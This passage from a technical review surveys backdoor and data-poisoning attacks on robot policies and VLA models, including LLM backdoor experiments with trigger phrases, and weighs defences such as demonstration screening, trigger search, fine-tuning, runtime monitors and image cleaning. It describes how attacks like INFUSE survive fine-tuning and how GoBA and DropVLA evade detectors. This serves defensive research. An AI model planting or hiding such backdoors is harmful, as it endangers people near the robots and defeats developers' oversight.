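Training without the added noise gave scores of 20.1 in Freeway and 385.4 in Breakout, so the noise lowered scores by about 17% in both games. The protection covered corruption of about 6% of the trajectories in Freeway but only 0.2% in Breakout.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues also report a much larger improvement. In Freeway, they can guarantee at least half of the return with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. But 0.008% of 976 trajectories is less than one, so the COPA figure presumably comes from a larger dataset. Also, COPA could certify return only for specific runs, cut to 400 of Freeway's 2,000 steps. The numbers in the table are a fairer comparison.

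A certificate for a single action can apply to a state that shows a trigger, unlike an average over the expert's states. If the attacker changed fewer records than the certificate allows for that state, the policy takes the same action as it would have after clean training. But these budgets are small. At the noise level in the table, the Freeway policies tolerated changes to an average of 145.5 individual steps out of 2 million, while a clean-label attack that patched 2.31% of the steps would change about 46,000.

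Certificates are more promising when the attacker supplies a few whole demonstrations. Poisoning 1% of the trajectories would corrupt about ten in Freeway, well within the average tolerance, but about 36 in Breakout, well beyond it. Neither paper tests cloned policies. The voting argument doesn't depend on rewards, so it should also apply to cloning, but it needs plenty of data. If a developer split the 50 demonstrations of a Libero task into 50 groups, each policy would have to learn the task from one demonstration.

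### Share or absolute number

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that collecting more clean data mostly doesn't make it harder to backdoor a large language model. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This makes the limits above less useful to a developer trying to prevent such backdoors.

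Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the way developers adapt VLA models. In one, they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German whenever a question ended with a trigger phrase. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples, the backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. In another, a trigger phrase made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, and again a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference.

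The number of poisoned samples needed is constant only with respect to the amount of clean data. With 1,000 samples, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90. The number also depends on the behaviour being implanted. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share of the data, but their backdoor, which made an AI agent leak credentials, never worked with fewer than 750. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) used triggers made of several phrases that all had to appear together. With ten phrases, most runs failed even with 10,000 samples.

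Clean data probably has this weak effect because it contains no triggers, and so no evidence against the attacker's response to them. This wouldn't apply to attacks without a trigger. When false and honest actions occur in the same states, as in LunarLander, additional honest records outweigh the false ones. In inverse reinforcement learning, the damage bound p·ε·‖w*‖ depends on the poisoned share, so doubling the honest data roughly halves the effect of a small fixed number of malicious demonstrations. If this reasoning is right, extra clean data protects well against general degradation but poorly against backdoors.

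Theory doesn't yet settle whether a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough to plant a backdoor, however large the dataset. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a simple classifier exactly and find a trade-off between the poisoned share of the data and the strength of the trigger. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as much needs a trigger ten times as strong if the classifier can't adapt its features to the data, but only about 3.2 times as strong if it can. The share still matters in this model, but the model assumes unlimited data, so their result doesn't cover a fixed number of poisoned examples.

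Robot studies also haven't separated the share of poisoned demonstrations from their number. Li and colleagues varied the share from 2% to 10%, and Guo and colleagues found that shares above 10% began to harm normal performance, but in both cases the number of poisoned demonstrations rose with the share. Huang and colleagues measured a conflict between clean and poisoned updates, which suggests that clean data can hinder a backdoor in a robot policy, at least when the attacker wants the robot to complete a whole new task. No one appears to have published a direct test, which would keep the number of poisoned demonstrations at, say, five while increasing the clean ones from 50 to 5,000.

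It is also unclear whether sample counts from language models should be compared with the number of corrupted demonstrations or the number of corrupted steps. Rewriting 20 steps in each of five demonstrations produces 100 false state-action pairs, more than the 50 to 90 samples in the German experiment. But steps from the same demonstration are so similar that the 100 pairs may teach the policy little more than five separate examples would.

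## Finding altered demonstrations before training

A developer can look for altered demonstrations and discard them before training, rather than train on all the data with a robust learner designed to limit the damage. Finding them requires something to compare each demonstration with, such as demonstrations known to be sound, the task's rewards or the rest of the dataset.

### Comparing demonstrations with trusted ones

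The repair method in *Divide and Repair* starts with a small set of demonstrations that a person has confirmed to be clean. Dasgupta uses two measures of how far each new demonstration departs from them.

One measure is overlap, which adds up how often a policy trained on the clean data would visit each state-action pair in the new demonstration τ:

overlap(τ) = Σ π_clean(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s).

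The first sum runs over the pairs (s, a) in τ, P is the probability that the clean policy is in state s at step t, and γ is the discount factor. The overlap is zero if the clean policy never produces any of the pairs in τ. The paper's formula instead takes the first sum over a clean trajectory, which is probably a mistake, because the result would then depend on τ only through its length.

The other measure is the Fréchet distance between two paths. It is the length of the shortest rope that could connect two people the whole way as each walks one of the paths from start to finish. They may slow down or stop, but not turn back.

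Both measures can miss a fall in the grid with the drop. Suppose all the trusted demonstrations take the six-move route and there is no discounting. The table compares that route with the cautious one through the top row, and with a path that follows the six-move route until it is above the last cell of the drop, then moves down into it.

| Path | Moves shared with the trusted route | Fréchet distance | Return |
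|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious route | 2 of 8 | 1 square | 13 |
| Fall from the last cell | 4 of 5 | 1 square | −104 |

The path that falls has more overlap than the cautious path and is no farther from the trusted one. Any rule that favours high overlap and short distances will therefore accept the path that falls if it accepts the cautious one. The Fréchet distance compares only states, so it also cannot detect an attacker who overwrites the recorded actions but leaves the states unchanged.

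Dasgupta trained a classifier to use these two numbers to accept or reject trajectories. It combines the votes of four standard classifiers trained on 400 LunarLander trajectories, some clean and some altered by the attacks on recorded actions. It learned to reject trajectories with almost no overlap or a Fréchet distance above about 1.5, with a curved boundary in between.

Dasgupta labelled a training trajectory "accept" if its return was at least 1 − ε_p times the best return, where ε_p is a small tolerance. The label did not depend on whether anyone had altered the trajectory, so it accepted altered trajectories that still landed well and excluded unaltered ones that landed badly.

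### Accepting unusual trajectories with a high return

A good demonstration may look very different from the trusted ones because it shows a new way to do the task. Dasgupta therefore overrides a rejection if the demonstration's return is more than 1 − ε_p times that of a clean trajectory. With ε_p = 0.2, the cautious route in the grid passes because its return of 13 is 87% of the clean trajectory's 15, above the 80% threshold, while the fall remains rejected.

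The classifier adds little once the override is in place. The method accepts a trajectory if either the classifier or the return check accepts it, so the classifier changes the outcome only when it accepts a trajectory with a low return. By Dasgupta's own labels, this is nearly always a mistake. A developer who can calculate returns would do about as well or better by checking the return alone. The classifier is more useful when new demonstrations come without rewards, as they usually do in behavioural cloning, but the developer then cannot use the override to accept good but unusual demonstrations that the classifier rejects.

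Dasgupta tested the classifier without the override on 1,000 trajectories.

| Length tested | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 75% | 0.780 |
| Half | 69% | 0.817 |
| Third | 71% | 0.810 |

Dasgupta reports that the classifier wrongly accepted adversarial trajectories less than 10% of the time. Most of its errors must have been false alarms, because it was wrong in 25% of cases for full trajectories and so must have rejected sound trajectories in more than 15% of all cases. For half trajectories, the false-alarm figure is more than 21%.

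The F1 score for halves points to a more serious problem. The score equals 2T/(2T + E), where T is the share of cases that the classifier correctly assigned to the class of interest and E is the share it got wrong. With E = 0.31, a score of 0.817 requires T to be about 0.69, which is equal to the share of all correct decisions. The classifier must therefore have misclassified almost every case in the other class. Since it missed few adversarial trajectories, it probably rejected nearly all the sound halves. This is hard to reconcile with Dasgupta's results for individual datasets, which include correct decisions in both classes.

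### Keeping the sound parts

Discarding a whole trajectory wastes usable data if an attacker has altered only the end. Dasgupta divides each trajectory into two or three equal parts and tests each part separately. The method then trains one policy for each stage of the task, using the trusted parts and any others that pass the test. When the spacecraft nears a state where one stage's demonstrations ended, the next stage's policy takes over.

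Rewards were higher after repair. In the 18 two-part tests with a poisoned share of 0.6 or 0.9, the median reward ranged from −549 to 218 before repair and from 261 to 277 afterwards.

However, in 12 of these tests the method rejected both halves, and the repaired median was 268.76 every time. Identical results from different datasets suggest that the policy learned only from the trusted demonstrations, even though 10% or 40% of the new trajectories were unaltered. In the other six tests, the method kept one half, and the repaired medians averaged 270.4, less than two points higher.

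Splitting into three parts made a larger difference. Trusted data alone gave a median of 255.52, while the two heavily poisoned datasets from which the method kept a part gave medians of 271.09 and 275.60. The results show that a learner with enough trusted demonstrations can do without the suspect ones. They provide little evidence about tasks with too few trusted demonstrations, where salvaging parts of trajectories would matter most.

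With a poisoned share of 0.3, the method kept all the demonstrations and the rewards didn't change, since the attacks had done little harm. Without the override, the classifier would have discarded half of the demonstrations in the two-part tests and 50% to 90% in the three-part tests. Dasgupta attributes these false alarms to differences in how the flights begin. They lowered the reward by only 1% to 3%.

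### Why worse behaviour need not look different

Dasgupta supports the divergence test with a theorem that if one policy earns substantially less than another, trajectories from the two policies differ by more than a threshold δ. To prove it by contradiction, Dasgupta assumes that the trajectories differ by at most δ, then sets δ to zero, supposedly without loss of generality. The trajectories must then be identical and have equal returns, which contradicts the premise that one policy earns less.

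Setting the threshold δ to zero loses generality. The argument shows only that a worse trajectory differs from a better one at some point, however slightly, but a practical threshold must be above zero because honest demonstrations also differ from one another. In the grid example, the trajectory with the fall passes any Fréchet threshold of one square or more, even though its return is 119 lower than the trusted route's.

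The theorem can fail even at zero if policies are stochastic. A policy that falls in one trip out of ten is much worse than the expert, but its other nine trips may be identical to the expert's. Dasgupta acknowledges that the converse is false, since a trajectory can diverge without being worse, and gives this as the reason for also checking rewards.

### Weighting demonstrations by their consistency

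A method that needs neither trusted demonstrations nor rewards comes from Hussein, Crowe and colleagues, in *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*. It looks for the demonstrations that agree best with one another. Each demonstration gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to M, the number of demonstrations the developer believes are trustworthy. The method solves

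min over weights w, max over policies π, of the entropy of π,

where π must reproduce the average features of the weighted demonstrations. For any given weights, the inner step finds the least committed policy that fits them, as in maximum entropy IRL. The outer step then chooses the weights that leave this policy as little uncertainty as possible. A demonstration that contradicts the others makes the expert seem less predictable, so it should end up with a weight of zero.

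Suppose six demonstrations pass through one cell, where four honest ones record "right" and two false ones record "down". With M = 4, choosing the four "right" demonstrations gives an entropy of zero, while swapping one of them for a "down" gives 0.56. With M = 2, the two "down" demonstrations also have zero entropy, so the method cannot distinguish them from honest ones by entropy. With M = 5, any selection includes a false one. The developer must therefore choose an M larger than the number of false demonstrations that agree with one another, but no larger than the number of honest ones.

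Hussein and colleagues tested the method on two simple control tasks with six demonstrations each. In Mountain-Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and in Acrobot, a two-part pendulum has to swing upwards. To make a false demonstration, they replaced the expert's actions and let the states follow from the new ones, so the recordings were physically consistent. When two of the six demonstrations were false, the method gave them a weight of zero and the other four a weight of one.

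They also recorded three people making tea 12 times each, in whatever order they liked, and added false demonstrations that left out an ingredient. Ordinary cloning became less accurate as more false demonstrations were added, while the weighted method stayed accurate until the false demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones. This is encouraging because the method still learned from the correct demonstrations even though they varied in order.

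The false demonstrations for the control tasks were easy to tell apart, however, because they contradicted the expert throughout. An attacker who copied the expert everywhere except in one rarely visited state would add very little entropy. If some honest demonstrators were clumsy, the method might discard their demonstrations and keep the attacker's.

### Looking for clusters of malicious trajectories

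Alipanah tried to separate expert demonstrations from those designed to mislead maximum entropy IRL. A neural network called a variational autoencoder compressed each trajectory into a short list of numbers (an embedding) and learned to reconstruct the trajectory's actions from the embedding and the sequence of states. Alipanah then reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them. Trajectories with similar structure should appear close together, even though the network receives no labels.

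In Four Rooms, the expert's trajectories formed a separate cluster, and the malicious ones lay farther from it as the similarity bound ε increased. In CliffWorld, the two groups overlapped, and the expert's trajectories split into several small clusters with malicious ones nearby.

Alipanah judged the separation by looking at the plots and did not report how many trajectories a detector would catch or wrongly flag. The plots also use colours to show which trajectories are malicious, which a developer wouldn't know. Without the colours, a developer would see several groups in the CliffWorld plot and have no obvious way to tell which to remove.

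The experimental setup may explain part of the difference between the tasks. Four Rooms trajectories are five times as long, so each contains more evidence, and the attacker there could also use larger values of ε. Detection looked less reliable in the task where poisoning did more damage for the same ε.

### Screening robot datasets

Builders of robot datasets already screen demonstrations, mainly to catch accidental errors. *AXIS* (2026) collects demonstrations from contributors who steer robots through a web browser. Its automatic checks reject recordings with missing fields, invalid numbers, impossible jumps between states or failed tasks. *Physical Words* (2026) also removes frozen motion and unusually short or long trajectories. Its thresholds start at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the data, and the researchers then adjust them by hand. Without that adjustment, each check with both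 a lower and an upper limit would flag about 2% of the data even if no demonstration had been altered.

*Physical Words* also keeps at most two demonstrations of a task when several follow nearly the same path, with wrist positions less than 2 cm apart at key moments. This would stop an attacker from gaining influence by submitting many copies of one false demonstration. For *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), staff watch each recording and judge it by twelve criteria, such as unintended contact and failure at the task.

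Such checks would catch careless attacks. The poisoned recordings in *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) repeat one camera image and one fixed action for a whole 15-second episode, which a test for frozen motion should detect. The more careful attack in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* leaves fewer signs because the arm can physically perform the false movement and the rest of the recording is unchanged. Huang and colleagues replayed the actions of their poisoned demonstrations to confirm that they worked, and checked for invalid values and misaligned images. Those recordings would probably pass every automatic check described in *AXIS* except the one for completing the stated task.

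A more searching approach is to measure how each demonstration affects training. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDrop*, start with a small set of verified demonstrations and train a VLA model on the unverified data for one pass. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each unverified sample, calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which that sample would change the model.
2. Find the ten verified samples with the most similar camera images among those with similar instructions, and average their gradients, giving closer matches more weight.
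3. Score the sample by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A negative score means that the sample would push the model away from the verified behaviour.
4. Average the scores over each demonstration, remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations, and train a fresh model on the rest.

Xu and colleagues tested RoboDrop on Libero after corrupting 10% of the demonstrations. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random corrupted demonstration as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. On the suite of longer tasks, RoboDrop scored 98.7% for altered actions and 96.1% for actions that no longer matched the images in time. Two earlier methods detected altered actions perfectly but scored only 62% and 69% on mismatched timing.

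In the Libero tests, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of demonstrations raised the average success rate from 91.3% to 95.1% for altered actions and from 84.0% to 91.6% for mismatched timing. On four real tasks where less-skilled operators had supplied 20% of the demonstrations, success rose from 35% to 67.5%. The method chose how many demonstrations to remove in the real tasks, but in the Libero tests the researchers gave it the true share of flawed demonstrations.

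Agia, Sinha and colleagues (*CUPID*, 2025) trace a policy's successes and failures back to its training demonstrations. They train a policy, run it 25 to 100 times, and score each success as +1 and each failure as −1. They then estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the actions the policy took. A demonstration that mainly encouraged the actions in failed runs gets a low score, and the developer can remove it and train again. The method doesn't need verified demonstrations, but someone has to run the policy and judge the outcomes.

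In one experiment, a robot learned a spurious correlation that resembles a backdoor. It had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Most of the horizontal demonstrations happened to have a white background, so the robot often pulled horizontally when it saw white, and the upper book fell. Agia and colleagues identified the demonstrations responsible, and removing them helped raise the success rate from 44% to 84%.

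The method could find them only because the tests used a white background. A backdoor causes no failures while its trigger is absent, so ordinary test runs would not lower the poisoned demonstrations' scores. Neither Agia and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested their methods on deliberate poisoning.

### False alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when poisoning is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 demonstrations are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags nine poisoned demonstrations and about 50 honest ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

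A realistic attack may alter very few demonstrations. Huang and colleagues poisoned five of 500. In tests on real robots, RoboDrop's best balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of good and bad demonstrations it classified correctly, was 95.6%. If it did equally well on both kinds here, it would catch nearly all five poisoned demonstrations but also flag about 22 honest ones. This estimate is optimistic because Xu and colleagues used the true labels to choose the best threshold, and because the bad demonstrations came from clumsy operators, who may be easier to detect than attackers.

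The harm from false alarms depends on what the developer does with the flagged demonstrations. Banning every flagged contributor would mostly punish honest people. Discarding the flagged demonstrations in the first example would remove nine of the ten poisoned ones and lose only about 5% of the good data. The developer could also check the 59 flagged recordings by hand, which is much less work than checking all 1,000.

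False alarms do more harm if they fall mainly on one useful way of doing the task. Agia and colleagues had a robot tuck a bin under a shelf-like receptacle, either by sliding it or picking it up and moving it. They then changed how the bin's weight was distributed so that sliding failed every time. Two methods that scored demonstration quality gave the pick-up demonstrations lower scores because they varied more, and the resulting policies kept sliding the bin. Scoring demonstrations by their effect on success favoured picking it up, and the robot then succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

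Verified demonstrations can introduce a similar bias. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulated tasks, people approached an object from the left, front or right. When all ten verified demonstrations came from the right, RoboDrop kept 34 of 36 skilled demonstrations from the right but only 10 of 17 from the left. With a random set of verified demonstrations, it kept 12 of 14 from the left. The resulting policies succeeded about 61% and 62% of the time, so the lost variety did little harm in that task. It could matter more in a situation where only the left approach worked.

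For tasks with several good solutions, Dasgupta suggests grouping the trusted trajectories by solution and comparing new trajectories with each group. This helps only with solutions that someone has already demonstrated and verified.

### Attackers who know the test

An attacker who knows a detector's threshold can treat it as a constraint and look for the most harmful demonstrations that still pass. Alipanah's optimisation already has this form, with the similarity bound ε as the threshold.

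How much harm an attacker can still do depends on what the detector measures. If the detector limits feature expectations, the bound p·ε·‖w*‖ still applies to a learner that matches average features. Halving the threshold therefore halves the possible loss, but also rejects more honest contributors whose behaviour is slightly unusual. Limiting the distance between paths offers no comparable protection. In the grid, a deviation of one square is enough for the robot to fall.

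Dasgupta expects attackers to adapt in this way and suggests modelling the learner and the demonstrator as players in a game, each planning for the other's response. *Divide and Repair* does not specify the game's strategies or payoffs, or test it, so it provides no evidence that a learner would do better with this approach. Its detection results come from attacks that were not designed to evade the classifier.

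Some attacks would pass these comparisons without any such adjustment. The clean-label attack of Kalra and colleagues changes neither the actions nor the car's path, so overlap and Fréchet distance based on the car's true position would stay the same. RoboDrop might also miss it, because each patched image is still paired with the correct action. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes demonstrations that would train a safe policy if a developer used them directly. They cause harm only if the developer uses them to train a model that generates synthetic demonstrations, so screening the original recordings is not enough.

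## Finding a compromised policy after training

A developer who missed the altered demonstrations, or who downloaded a finished model without the demonstrations, can still examine the trained policy. The developer can find or disarm a backdoor by searching the policy for a trigger, retraining it on clean data, or monitoring it while it runs.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

In ordinary testing, a developer runs the policy many times and counts its successes. General degradation shows up in these tests because it changes the policy's behaviour in the situations they sample. If poisoning lowers a robot's success rate from 95% to 60%, 20 test runs will contain about eight failures instead of one.

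Running more tests does not help find a backdoor if none of them contains its trigger. Putting extra objects in view helps only if the trigger is among them. If the trigger is one of 1,000 common workshop objects, a developer who tests 50 of them at random has a 5% chance of including it. Adding objects will not find a trigger that is a phrase or a starting posture.

Sometimes the poisoning also harms ordinary performance. In *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a policy backdoored with BadVLA controlled a real robot arm that had to put strawberries in a bowl. Without the trigger, it succeeded in 17 of 30 runs, compared with 26 for a clean policy. But a developer who had only the backdoored policy could not make this comparison and might conclude that the task was hard. On a block-stacking task, the gap was smaller, with 28 successes for the backdoored policy and 30 for the clean one.

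### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer can search for a trigger without knowing what it looks like. The developer adds patterns to clean images and looks for one that makes the model give the same wrong output every time. If a small pattern is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. The search also requires the model's parameters, which the developer uses to calculate how each pixel affects the output.

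The method suits image classifiers, which have a short list of possible wrong answers. A robot policy has no such list, and *TMT* points out that a triggered robot need not repeat any fixed action. The search also finds only the kinds of trigger it covers, so a search for image patches will miss a trigger phrase in the instruction.

In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, on two VLA models. The robots did four real tasks, such as grasping a can and lifting a cube, with 30 trials for each combination of model, task and defence. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the camera's view, and 30% of the data was poisoned. Averaged over models and tasks, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with no defence, 71% with UNICORN and 58% with BTI-DBF, which also fine-tunes the model. Task success without the trigger fell from 85%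 to 75% with UNICORN and 77% with BTI-DBF.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning a suspect policy requires access to its parameters and a set of trusted demonstrations, but not knowledge of the trigger. Because the trusted demonstrations don't contain the trigger, the backdoor fades only if fine-tuning happens to alter the parameters it depends on.

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in a base OpenVLA model, then fine-tuned it on clean demonstrations from four Libero suites, as a customer might. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 7.8% for ordinary data poisoning with a patch, 31.7% for BadVLA and 95.3% for their own attack, INFUSE. The INFUSE attacker controls the base model and confines the backdoor to parts that fine-tuning barely changes. When they put the backdoor in the parts that change most, its success rate fell to 10.8%.

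BadVLA lasted much longer in its original tests, where its success rate was still 71% to 100% after fine-tuning on a different Libero suite. The models had learned different tasks before fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference, but how durable this backdoor is remains uncertain.

Resetting some of the model's parameters has also given inconsistent results. Zhou, Wei and colleagues found that resetting up to 20% of the modules left INFUSE with a success rate of 90.4%. When Fu and colleagues tried a 20% reset, the success rate averaged 60% and ranged from 21% on one suite to 99% on another.

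Retraining works much better when the developer has the trigger. *TMT* recorded pairs of views that differed only in whether the trigger was present, then trained a copy of the backdoored model to respond to both views with the action the original model took in the clean one. With the trigger present, the success rate rose from at most 0.4% to between 92% and 96%. Without it, the success rate changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. This method could repair a robot after an incident has exposed the trigger, but it can't help a developer who doesn't know the trigger.

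### Monitoring the robot's movements

A safety filter checks each command against limits on joint position, speed and force, or keeps the arm out of forbidden areas. It needs the robot's current state and a model of its dynamics, but no access to the policy. It can therefore protect a robot that runs a downloaded model, and it works the same way whatever the trigger is. In the grid with the drop, a filter given the drop's location would block the fatal move.

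Such a filter can't detect a movement that stays within every physical limit but serves the wrong purpose, such as putting a part in the wrong box. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* gives two more examples, smoothly dropping a workpiece and inserting a battery the wrong way round. The researchers didn't test a separate filter, but their attack usually worked despite the limits built into the arms' own controllers.

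### Monitoring the policy's internal representations

Another kind of monitor checks the policy's internal representations while the robot works. It learns their normal pattern from runs without a trigger, then raises an alarm when they depart from it. The developer needs a set of trusted runs and access to the representations at every step, but no examples of the trigger. The monitor can't detect a triggered state if its representations stay within the normal range. It also can't show that a policy is compromised before the trigger first appears.

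The monitor in *TMT* has two parts. One scores how typical each input to the policy is, given the previous inputs. The other predicts how the network's representation should change from one layer to the next and measures the prediction error. Fu and colleagues' monitor, TrustVLA, instead estimates how uncertain the model is about each part of the image. In the attacks they studied, the trigger made this uncertainty almost uniform across the image.

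The TMT paper compares TMT with ten other detectors, including TrustVLA's. The detectors were fitted to trigger-free runs of three Libero tasks and tested on seven others. A false alarm is a trigger-free run with at least one alert.

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | TMT: detected | TMT: false alarms | TrustVLA: detected | TrustVLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | disrupts the task | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
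| GoBA | redirects the robot | 83.4% | 8.6% | 18.0% | 50.9% |
| DropVLA | opens the gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Against GoBA, TrustVLA raised alarms more often in normal runs than in triggered ones. In Fu and colleagues' own tests, it had detected 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA runs and all 2,000 INFUSE runs, with no false alarms. A likely reason is that BadVLA deliberately trains the model to represent triggered images very differently from normal ones, which is the kind of difference these monitors detect. GoBA and DropVLA work through altered demonstrations, so they are a better guide to what an attacker who controls only the data could hide.

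Much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar tasks. When fitted to runs of all the tasks, TMT detected 95.4% of GoBA runs with a 0.6% false alarm rate, and several older detectors also had high detection rates.

The DropVLA figure in the table also depends on an earlier attack, because TMT selects which pair of layers to monitor using a triggered run it has already detected on a familiar task. Without monitoring those layers, it detected only 15.2% of DropVLA runs on unfamiliar tasks. Even with the monitoring, the alarm came on average 5.7 policy queries after the trigger appeared. Each query produces a chunk of several actions, so the gripper could open before anyone stopped the robot.

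False alarms matter more for a robot that repeats a short task all day. At 180 runs an hour, they would stop the robot about once an hour if the false-alarm rate were 0.6%, and about 15 times an hour if it were 8.6%.

On a real robot arm, TMT detected every GoBA run on two unfamiliar tasks, with no false alarms. RND, a simple anomaly detector, did the same, though it had caught only 0.6% of GoBA runs in the simulated test. The real tasks were therefore probably much easier to monitor.

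### Cleaning the camera image

A developer can also remove a suspected trigger from the image before the policy receives it. This requires controlling the connection between the camera and the policy. The methods below also need some clean recordings and access to the policy's attention, which indicates how strongly the policy relies on each part of the image.

Cleaning the image can't remove a trigger that isn't in it, and *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes triggers in the robot's joint positions and in its instructions. BackdoorVLA, an attack Li and colleagues introduced in *AttackVLA*, combines an object with a phrase, so cleaning the image could remove the object but not the phrase.

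Degrading the whole image does little to stop the attack. In tests by Zhou, Wei and colleagues, INFUSE still had a success rate of 87.5% after heavy JPEG compression. They suggest that the model recognises the trigger as an object and doesn't depend on fine detail that compression would destroy.

Cleaning only the suspicious parts is more effective. Li, Fu and colleagues developed Bera, which compares the representation of each image patch with those from successful clean runs and checks whether the patch attracts unusual attention in the network's deeper layers. It replaces patches that stand out on both measures with reconstructions based on the rest of the image. In the trials with the checkerboard trigger, Bera cut the attack's average success from 93% to 7%, while the policy's task success without the trigger fell only from 85% to 83%.

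Stopping the attack doesn't always restore the task. On DexGraspVLA, one of the two models, the attack still succeeded in 8% of triggered runs with Bera, and the robot did its intended task in 74%. In the other 18% or so, it did neither. Bera was also less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene.

TrustVLA cleans the image only after its monitor raises an alarm. It looks for a small region whose removal brings the monitor's score back to normal, then fills that region from its surroundings. If no such region exists, it is meant to stop the robot safely. In simulation, TrustVLA raised the success rate under BadVLA's trigger from zero to between 84% and 98%.

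On the real arm, the repair raised success from 1 run in 30 to 15 for the strawberries and 24 for the blocks, close to the 17 and 28 successes the same policy achieved without the trigger. But the repair depends on the monitor, so it would seldom start against GoBA or DropVLA on unfamiliar tasks. Fu and colleagues don't claim to recover from triggers that cover the whole image or can't be separated from the objects in the task.

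### Fine-tuning and image cleaning on an industrial arm

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* compares fine-tuning with image cleaning on the same backdoored policy, which sorts screws by colour but drops a screw when the trigger is present. The cleaning method uses clean demonstrations to identify the parts of the image that matter for the task and leaves them unchanged. In the rest of the image, it uses the policy's attention to find suspicious regions and paints over them. The table gives the results with the trigger present.

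| Defence | Runs in which the attack worked | Runs in which the robot completed its task |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 2% clean data | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning, 4% clean data | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning, 8% clean data | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Image cleaning | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The two counts for image cleaning can't both describe the same five runs, because if the robot completed its task in all five, the attack can't have worked in one of them. The counts may come from separate sets of runs, or one of them may be wrong.

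The samples are also very small. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48% (the lower end of the exact 95% interval), and one successful attack in five with a true rate as high as 72%. The evidence that cleaning restores the task is still fairly strong, because a difference of five out of five versus none out of five would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. There is weaker evidence that cleaning stops the attack more often than fine-tuning does, since one successful attack in five and three or four in five could easily come from the same underlying rate.

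Fine-tuning did much worse here than in the tests by Zhou, Wei and colleagues, where it nearly eliminated ordinary data poisoning. The amount of clean data could explain the difference. If the percentages refer to the original 50 demonstrations, the developer fine-tuned on only one, two or four of them, whereas a full Libero suite has 500. The industrial result therefore shows only that fine-tuning on a little clean data is not enough.

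Cleaning the images slowed the robot only slightly. In ten minutes of continuous work, a robot controlled from an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, completed 31 cycles without cleaning and 32 with it. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer designed for robots, the count fell from 32 to 29, which is about two extra seconds per cycle. Some of that difference may be due to chance, as the extra cycle on the RTX 4090 must be.

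The researchers state two main limits. The method assumes the trigger is in the background, so it doesn't cover triggers on the arm or the objects it handles. It also checks only images, so it doesn't protect against triggers in the robot's instructions.

### Defences tested only on reinforcement learners

Li and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Safety in Embodied AI*, lists just one backdoor defence for robot control, PolicyCleanse. It detects a trigger by the drop in reward that follows, then trains the policy to forget its response to the trigger. Its developers tested it on reinforcement learners that compete against each other in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. According to the survey, all other such defences had been tested only on Atari video games. To use a method like PolicyCleanse on a cloned policy, a developer would first have to supply a score for each run.

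Bera, TrustVLA, TMT and the industrial-arm method all protect policies learned from demonstrations, so the survey's conclusion that defences have not kept up with attacks on VLA models is no longer entirely true. But in the tests of these four defences, the attacker either rewrote the recorded actions or controlled the training. None of the tests included a backdoor planted by changing only the observations, as Kalra and colleagues did in a racing game. Image cleaning might well remove a patch in the corner of the picture, but no one appears to have tried it on a policy poisoned this way.
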